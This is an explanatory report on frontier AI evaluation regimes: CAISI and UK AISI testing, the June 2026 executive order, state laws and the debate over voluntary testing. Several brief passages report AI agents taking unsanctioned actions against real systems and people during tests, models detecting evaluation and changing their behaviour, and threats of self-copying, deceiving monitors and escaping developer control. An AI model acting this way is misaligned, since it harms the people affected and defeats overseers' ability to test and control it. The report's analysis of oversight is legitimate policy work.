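# Voluntary and Mandatory Evaluation of Frontier AI Models: The Regimes and Who Supports Them

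## What frontier AI evaluation is and what makes it voluntary or mandatory

Frontier AI evaluation is the structured testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers examine what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. AI companies began to write formal policies for this testing in 2023, and governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have since set up bodies that test models themselves or supervise the companies' testing. Most outside testing still depends on the developer's agreement, though the European Union and three American states now impose some legal duties. How far those duties should reach is one of the main disputes in AI policy.

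### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Under that definition, a model leaves the category once newer models put it more than a year behind.

California and the federal government define frontier models differently. California's 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (the June 2026 order) defines a "covered frontier model" as one that the director of the National Security Agency finds to be above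 a classified threshold of cyber capability (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). A model trained with modest compute but unusually skilled at breaking into networks could therefore fall under the federal order and outside the California law. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability because risk follows more directly from what a model can do than from the resources used to train it.

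### What an evaluation tests

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons (many add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons), cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which a model does the work of an expert researcher and so speeds up the building of its successors. Some also cover loss of human control, such as a model copying itself across servers or deceiving the people monitoring it.

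Developers usually start from a threat model, a plausible route from an AI model's abilities to a catastrophe. They derive a capability threshold from it and test the AI model against that threshold. In the OpenAI framework that METR quoted in December 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the framework requires safeguards even during development. The evidence may come from exam-style questions that experts have also answered, or from an uplift trial, in which researchers measure how much the model adds to what people can do without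 it.

Evaluators and developers have now recorded instances of loss of control. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and two developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. UK AISI counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

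A tester who gets a model to display a dangerous ability has shown that the ability exists, but finding nothing is weaker evidence because the tester may not have tried hard enough. For this reason, seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities. Even a determined tester may be misled, because recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

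### Who does the testing

The developer knows its model best and can test it at every stage of training, but it also wants to sell the model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product can launch on time.

Independent evaluators, such as METR itself and Apollo Research, do not share that interest, but they have less access. Schwab and colleagues cite evaluators' reports that access is inconsistent and that they are given days rather than weeks. Companies can choose to give more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally and the risk that those agents might escape the companies' control.

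Government bodies also test models, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Developers may give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), so that its staff can see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the two institutes before release found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testers catch problems a company has missed, even when the company could have refused the testing, though it is unknown how much the testers missed.

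### Evaluation, disclosure, audit and licensing

Suppose a developer has promised to test whether its next model would help a novice make a known pathogen. Running the test is evaluation, and publishing the method and result is disclosure. In an audit, an auditor later checks that the developer ran the test and acted on the result as its policy requires. Licensing applies only if the developer needs a government's permission to release the model.

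Brundage and colleagues use "audit" broadly, for a systematic examination by a qualified party that may include new tests of the model as well as checks on the company's claims. Audits under the law Illinois enacted in July 2026 look narrower. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors there confirm that a developer complies with its own standards. A company with undemanding standards might therefore pass easily.

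Licensing causes the most confusion, because testing models before release can look much like approving them. In 2026, some US officials likened their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that authorises medicines, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the order that the president then signed states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, scores testing separately from whether a developer needs approval or a licence to deploy. A country earns the top grade for testing if red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), system-level evaluation and pre-deployment assessment are in place.

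### Five steps of compulsion

Evaluation can be mandatory in several respects. A regime can require a developer to test its model, publish what it does, give outsiders access, wait for the result before releasing the model, or act on a bad result. It can impose some of these requirements without the others. Existing arrangements fall into five levels, ordered by how little choice they leave the developer.

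1. Self-testing by choice. The developer writes its own framework, runs its own tests and may revise either, as Anthropic does under its Responsible Scaling Policy.
2. Outside testing by agreement. A government body or independent evaluator tests the model on terms that the developer may decline or leave, such as the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.
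3. A legal duty to test or disclose. The developer still does the work itself but may not skip it or keep it wholly private. Under California's SB 53, for example, large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.
4. A legal duty to admit an outsider. Illinois will require large developers to retain an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit, the first such state mandate according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.
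5. A government power to block. Officials can stop a release or order a withdrawal, as when the US government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, an episode that appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Waiting and obeying belong to the fifth step only when the law requires them, and a developer can also agree to wait. The June 2026 order provides for up to 30 days of government access to a covered frontier model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Because the developer may decline, this still counts as outside testing by agreement, even though the 30 days may resemble a review period.

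One regime can occupy more than one step. The EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but does not require a third party to take part. It also gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to supervise and impose fines. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States and China, and found evaluation bodies in eleven. Of these bodies, only the AI Office could act on its findings. UK AISI runs some of the most extensive tests in the sample but has no statutory mandate.

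A stronger legal obligation does not necessarily mean a deeper test. Under an agreement that the developer could have refused, CAISI's staff may examine an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, whereas a developer can meet a legal duty to publish with a document it wrote itself. California's legislators accepted this deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and then empowers government bodies to check their claims. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks but lets them decide much of the content.

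### Compulsion in law and compulsion in practice

Illinois' frontier AI law is mandatory because it sets a duty, an enforcer and a penalty for refusal. A first breach can cost a developer up to $1 million and each later breach up to $3 million, and only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The June 2026 order attaches no penalty to a refusal, so the framework is voluntary on this test.

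A developer that refuses a voluntary evaluation may still lose customers, and the largest customer is often the state. Japan's government requires testing from companies that sell it generative AI, though a company that does not want the contract has no obligation to test. Officials can also apply pressure without a contract. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and the researchers call the effect "administrative and commercial compulsion, rather than legal force". Refusing a voluntary test also gives supporters of stricter laws an argument for them. The Congressional Research Service points to proposed US federal legislation that would mandate evaluation before release.

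American lawyers quickly saw the same possibility in the June 2026 order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the arrangement "voluntary in form" and drew clients' attention to the classified benchmarks and the government-managed review window behind it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) said participation "may become an industry norm". These forecasts to clients were made before the framework existed, so they show that well-placed advisers expected pressure on developers, but not that any developer gave way to it. If developers begin to wait for government approval that no law requires, the result is de facto licensing.

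Practical compulsion is harder to observe than legal compulsion, and probably harder to contest, because there may be no text to read or penalty to appeal. The White House completed its framework in August 2026 but had still not released it the following month, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). But a legal duty can also require little. The great majority of the safety-testing provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined, both binding and non-binding, name a type of test but do not specify the threshold, the benchmark or what would count as failing.

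### Chronology

- 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July; the first company safety framework follows in September.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025, announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023.
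- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- May 5, 2026: CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on June 2; later that month the government requires Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.
- July 6, 2026: Illinois enacts yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028.
- August 2026: The European Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2; the White House completes its voluntary testing framework.
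- October 2026: METR independently assesses how far AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.

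## How government testing of unreleased models works

An American developer can submit an unreleased model for government testing in two ways, both voluntary. It can sign an agreement with CAISI, as five companies had done by May 2026, or use the June 2026 order's framework for models with strong cyber capabilities. CAISI also has a role in that framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

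### Testing under an agreement with CAISI

Google DeepMind signed its agreement in May 2026, together with Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the arrangement in general terms. Under the agreements, CAISI may evaluate a model before its public release, assess it again afterward and carry out related research.

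Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in August 2024. NIST has since renegotiated them to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The terms of testing can therefore change with the government's priorities, without any new law. One purpose NIST now lists is to understand the state of international AI competition, which has more to do with rivalry between countries than with the safety of a particular model.

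When a developer such as Google DeepMind has a new model nearly ready, the first step is to settle which version CAISI receives. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that CAISI sometimes receives only versions with their usual safeguards, though NIST gives no figures.

CAISI then tests for capabilities that matter to national security, ranging from cyberattacks to biological weapons. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, presumably so that evaluators can use secret material. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

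The results go to the developer and a limited group of officials, and the public has no right to see them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier companies.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total appears to combine tests before and after release, so it is unclear how often CAISI examined a model early enough to influence its launch.

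If CAISI finds that an unguarded model can, for example, break into a company's network without help, its staff can explain the finding to the developer and brief other agencies. They cannot order a repair, delay the release or impose a fine, and they cannot require a developer to submit a model for testing. NIST hopes the tests will lead to "voluntary product improvements", and Brundage and colleagues reported that developers have made such improvements after earlier government tests. Other parts of the government can compel developers to act, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026, but those powers do not come from the testing agreements.

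*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, compares government testing of AI models with car safety testing. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. CAISI tests AI models, but it sets no binding standards and has stopped publishing its research.

### Money, leadership and the halt to public reports

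CAISI receives $10 million a year. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Even OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name matches President Trump's September 29 order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use.

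In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, to work under its science and technology director and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think being nearer the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding. Neither report contains evidence that anyone altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if someone did, because they can no longer read the findings.

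The first account of the halt in publication came in June, when Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The evidence for the instruction comes from unnamed sources. There is stronger evidence that publication stopped, since members of Congress were asking about it by August and it had not resumed when the Associated Press wrote in November. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public transparency, so officials could end the reports without breaking any promise to the public in those agreements.

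### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

President Trump signed the order on June 2, after cancelling an earlier signing ceremony. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up the new scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The text in the Federal Register does not name CAISI, and it mentions NIST's director only as one of the officials the three departments must consult.

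These agencies suit a scheme that covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. For a developer that takes part, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Officials assess its cyber capabilities with a classified benchmarking process. They share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the developer may not learn exactly why its model crossed the threshold.
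3. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer during this period.
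5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will have early access.

The inclusion of trusted partners explains much of the design. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and early access lets defenders repair their systems first. Section 2 of the order refers to making cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The 30 days are therefore partly a safety check and partly the beginning of a head start for defenders.

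The thirty-day maximum applies to the period before release to the partners, so the public may have to wait much longer. Section 3 does not cover a developer that skips the partners and releases its model to everyone at once.

The order also doesn't specify which tests the agencies should run during the 30 days, or what should happen if they find something alarming. It disclaims any licensing requirement, but that clause covers only "this section", so it doesn't remove any power the government has under other laws. A general clause at the end states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that objected to the NSA's decision could not use the order itself to challenge it in court.

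### What the order leaves undefined

The order's largest gap is the threshold for a covered frontier model, which it leaves to the classified process. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing appropriations and doesn't make clear who should do technical work such as building the benchmark. It says dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

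The same analysis identifies drawbacks for companies that do take part. Officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own red teaming. Holding such details in one place also makes the government a more attractive target for hackers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The order is slightly ambiguous on this point. The sentence that gives the director the "determination" follows one about setting the threshold, and it could refer to the threshold, to the decision on each model, or to both. The federation reads it as both, which seems the natural reading, since the order names nobody else to decide on individual models.

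The federation would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, and leave the final decision with the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting government pressure.

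The federation also points out that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners. Early access gives a bank or power company a commercial as well as a security advantage, because it can find and fix its weaknesses before others do. A firm that the government and the developer pass over has no published standard to appeal to. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does.

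### The unpublished framework

Officials may have filled many of these gaps in the framework itself. On August 3, 2026, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration had met its deadline and that the tests were to measure models' offensive cyber capabilities. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the metrics or said when companies would begin to use the framework.

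By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the missing details. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covered the suit and criticism from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit. A week later CBS News found that the framework was still secret. That month the nonprofit reached an agreement with the government under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined in early November to produce key documents. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

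Keeping the cyber benchmark secret is easy to defend, because publishing it would let developers train their models on it and show hostile governments which abilities worry the NSA most. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process, not the rules on how a developer enters the scheme, how long a review lasts or who chooses the partners. Officials could probably publish most of these rules without revealing any test questions. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework answers the questions that the Congressional Research Service raised in July, or verify that a developer can refuse without consequences.

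### The White House accord and company-hired evaluators

The administration's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The accord relies on evaluators whom the companies hire themselves. "Super Intelligence" in the title refers to AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

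*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the two-page accord asks for. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved.

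A company could satisfy the "auditor or evaluator" wording with very different kinds of review. An auditor might go through the records to confirm that the monitoring was switched on, while an evaluator might provoke the model into misbehaving to see whether the monitoring detects it. The second exercise would reveal far more about the model. In both cases the outsider assesses the company's controls, whereas CAISI mainly assesses what the model can do.

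The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

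The accord and CAISI's testing agreements do not cover the same companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five companies whose agreements with CAISI are public.

The accord creates no legal duty, though it acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the United States would keep to self-regulation. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would check the companies' compliance, according to ABC News. The December deadlines help somewhat, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor, but the published deadlines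 do not commit a company to disclose what the auditor finds.

### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory mandate, so it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or to act on its findings.

ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that the British institute has roughly $80 million a year. A larger budget can pay for specialists and for the computing power that long tests need, though it gives an institute no right of access to models. It may also make cooperation more attractive to developers, who get more expert testing in return for access.

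In 2026 the British and American institutes differed most clearly in what they published. In July UK AISI published an account of the unsanctioned actions that AI agents had taken during its capability tests. Outsiders could learn from it how the agents behaved and also what risks came with testing them, which a tester might well prefer to keep quiet. By then the American centre had reportedly been under instructions for about a month to publish nothing on the capabilities of leading models. Both institutes rely on agreements that developers are free to refuse, so the voluntary basis of the American tests cannot by itself explain why their results are secret.

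## The case for keeping evaluation voluntary

The Trump administration defends voluntary evaluation mainly on economic grounds. The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, adds that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them".

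Supporters of voluntary evaluation differ over how much testing they want. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, proposed a regular federal testing period in May 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House "AI czar" until March, was more wary. Later in May he helped stop a draft order under which developers could have submitted models up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied the president against it, although Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, which Sacks praised.

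### What the president can require under existing law

In early May the White House was reportedly considering a "review system" that would give officials first access to new models. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) responded that the president probably cannot force developers to take part. It considered three statutes and quickly rejected two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would be unlikely to accept the stretched readings each would require.

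The Defense Production Act took them longer, because President Biden had relied on it for his 2023 AI order. Congress passed the act in 1950 so that the government could compel industry to produce what the country needed for its defence in an emergency. Ball and Frazier go through three of its parts:

- Title I lets the president direct companies to accept defence contracts and put them first. Vetting a model that a company plans to sell to the public has little direct connection to any particular defence effort.
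- Title III lets the president encourage the production of critical goods with grants and loan guarantees. These are incentives, and a company can turn them down.
- Title VII lets the government collect information from companies, for example by inspecting their "books, records and properties". The Commerce Department may use it to assess the country's industrial base.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest to letting the government demand a model. But Ball and Frazier argue that it mainly helps officials administer the rest of the act, and that its usual purpose is to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

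This reasoning is stronger against compelled access than against compelled reporting. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes Biden's order as requiring developers to share safety test results, and test results look much more like a company's records than the model itself does. Ball and Frazier also call their review preliminary, since the administration had not explained what authority it thought it had. Their shortlist did not include export controls, which the government used against Anthropic the following month.

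Even if they are right about all three statutes, the argument gives only the president a good reason to proceed by agreement. Congress can legislate, and several of its members want to. Senator Mark Warner said in *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) that bipartisan bills, and each of the last three intelligence authorisation bills his committee had passed, already contained proposals like those in the June order. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models. Some opponents of approval rules also think the decision belongs to Congress. *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (Taxpayers Protection Alliance, 2026) praises the president for rejecting an approval process and asks Congress for a single national framework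 "favorable to innovation".

### Ball and Frazier's testing window

Ball and Frazier wanted to close a gap in knowledge. A developer may know for weeks or months that its new model can break into computer networks, while the hospitals and local governments that will face the attacks are unaware of it. Their example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that UK AISI found could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

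Under their proposal, a developer with a model that has materially new capabilities would let CAISI test it with "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations" two or three weeks before general release. Nobody in the process could stop the release. If CAISI found that the model would expose critical infrastructure to attack, it would immediately tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA's director could then draw on the existing federal Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public and private organisations find and repair their weaknesses.

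The plan needs no new legislation, but it needs a generous reading of the Homeland Security Act. To use the fund, CISA's director must find that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify. But a release makes many attacks more likely without pointing to any one of them, so the requirement that the incident be "specific" is hard to meet. Misreading this Act would matter less than misreading the Defense Production Act, because the government would be offering help rather than compelling a company to hand over its product.

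Frazier later described section 3 of the June order as similar to this proposal, though Ball went on to criticise the order. Unlike the proposal, the order relies on a classified benchmark instead of public evaluations, and its longer window comes before release to trusted partners rather than before release to everyone.

Ball and Frazier end by appealing to developers' self-interest, describing a voluntary framework as "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table". Other opponents of mandatory testing fear that a voluntary framework will lead to a mandatory one. Sacks reportedly told Trump that a future administration could easily make the voluntary procedure in the May draft compulsory. NetChoice, a technology trade association, said it feared that the framework in the signed order "will not remain voluntary" without further safeguards or a law from Congress. On either view, developers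 cooperate partly because they fear something stricter.

### Reputation and liability

The proposal assumes that developers will agree to the window without being forced, mainly because, Ball and Frazier argue, no company wants to see the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". They imagine a developer releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. Politicians could blame the model for a disputed result, and the developer would struggle to prove them wrong. A federal test before release would give the developer some protection.

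Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is the best evidence for keeping evaluation voluntary. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) points out that Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and withheld the model from the public without a government mandate. It then gave a few companies, including Amazon and Google, access so they could strengthen their defences. Lyons concludes that companies have "reputational and commercial incentives to self-police when the stakes are high".

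These incentives weaken when a rival is about to release a similar model. The company that waits may lose customers, and its caution protects the public less if the same capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", in an essay that *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes with approval. Mythos had a competitor within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Kahn describes as almost as capable. OpenAI also released its model only to selected partners, but with looser limits than Anthropic's. The looser limits are consistent with the worry about competition, although two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

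Reputation also depends on what the public can see. Newspapers can accuse a company of bypassing federal testing only if they know which models the government has tested, and CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. Ball and Frazier's argument would be stronger if the administration had chosen the public evaluations they proposed instead of secret ones.

Sacks would add legal liability to the pressure of reputation. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down on their own but should stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Lyons similarly argues that lawsuits would show which capabilities and design choices cause real injuries, and that industry standards could develop from the results.

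Liability works well for harms that are frequent and small enough to compensate. It is much less convincing for a pathogen or an attack on the power grid, where the first case may be a disaster and the damages may exceed everything the company owns. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless, would increase the pressure on companies. But Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI.

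### Terms that can change with the technology

Lyons admits that industry standards emerge in a "slower and messier" way than a licensing regime, but practitioners can revise them as they learn. A statute that named particular tests in 2026 might require developers to keep running them long after every new model had passed them all or failed them all. CAISI's first agreements, by contrast, have already changed once without action by Congress.

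Lyons also doubts that a government could ever certify a model as safe. Regulators can measure and bound a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model can respond to an almost unlimited range of inputs, and even its developer cannot predict every failure. Lyons gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods, which developers have been unable to eliminate. An official certificate might therefore provide a "false sense of security". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute used the same phrase in a May 2026 newsletter article that Encode, an AI advocacy group, reprinted. Chilson argued that laboratory testing can reveal only so much about a technology that people will use in many different settings.

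The point about certificates is good, but hallucination is a poor comparison for most frontier testing, because an evaluator doesn't need to predict all of a model's mistakes to show that it can break into a network. Lyons and Chilson's doubts about clean results apply equally to voluntary testing, and a company could advertise a clean result from CAISI just as it could advertise a licence.

Flexible terms can also be weakened as easily as strengthened. The administration ended CAISI's public reports without changing any law, and the review window in the June order shrank from 90 days to 30 after a few telephone calls. In a September 2026 letter to senators, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A law could avoid much of the rigidity by requiring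 tests and letting an agency update them. That would preserve most of the flexibility Lyons values, though an agency would still probably move more slowly than a company revising its own policy.

### Delay and competition with China

Sacks made the argument about China most directly in a television interview a week after Trump signed the order. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said that with an "FDA for AI", "we could lose this AI race to China". He put the American lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts". Trump had given a similar reason for cancelling the May signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

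Free-market groups cite drug regulation as a warning. In *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance argues that officials who fear blame will demand unnecessary tests. Marchand notes that the Food and Drug Administration approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as a decade earlier, although the number of experimental drugs in testing had risen from around 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000 from 2022. These figures could reflect an over-cautious agency or a larger number of drugs that do not work, so they cannot show how much delay the agency causes.

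If each day of review shortened America's lead by a day, a 90-day review would use up a third to a half of the lead Sacks described, and a 30-day review would use up a ninth to a sixth. But a review before release does not stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in the newsletter article that barriers to release would lengthen the period in which companies have advanced models that the public and independent experts cannot examine. Her argument is a serious objection to approval rules, but it also implies that American developers would keep moving forward during a review.

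In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks called the 30-day limit a "game changer" because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases". If he is right about a voluntary 30-day review, a compulsory one of the same length should not delay releases either, provided that it ends on time whatever the officials find. Delay is mostly a risk when reviews are open-ended or officials can refuse approval.

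China is also an awkward example for opponents of approval. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, says that since 2023 Beijing has required public-facing generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register before deployment. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied, which turned registration into licensing. By Sacks's own estimate, Chinese developers were still only six to nine months behind. Strict approval has evidently not stopped them from competing, though they might have been closer without the rules.

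### Approval as leverage over speech and rivals

Loesel discusses China to illustrate the risk of political control. If a company needs government approval to earn revenue from a model, the government can extract concessions. The first condition for approval might be one that few people would oppose, such as that the model refuses to help build cyberweapons. A later administration might ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". In China, Loesel writes, regulators already check whether models conform to "core socialist values".

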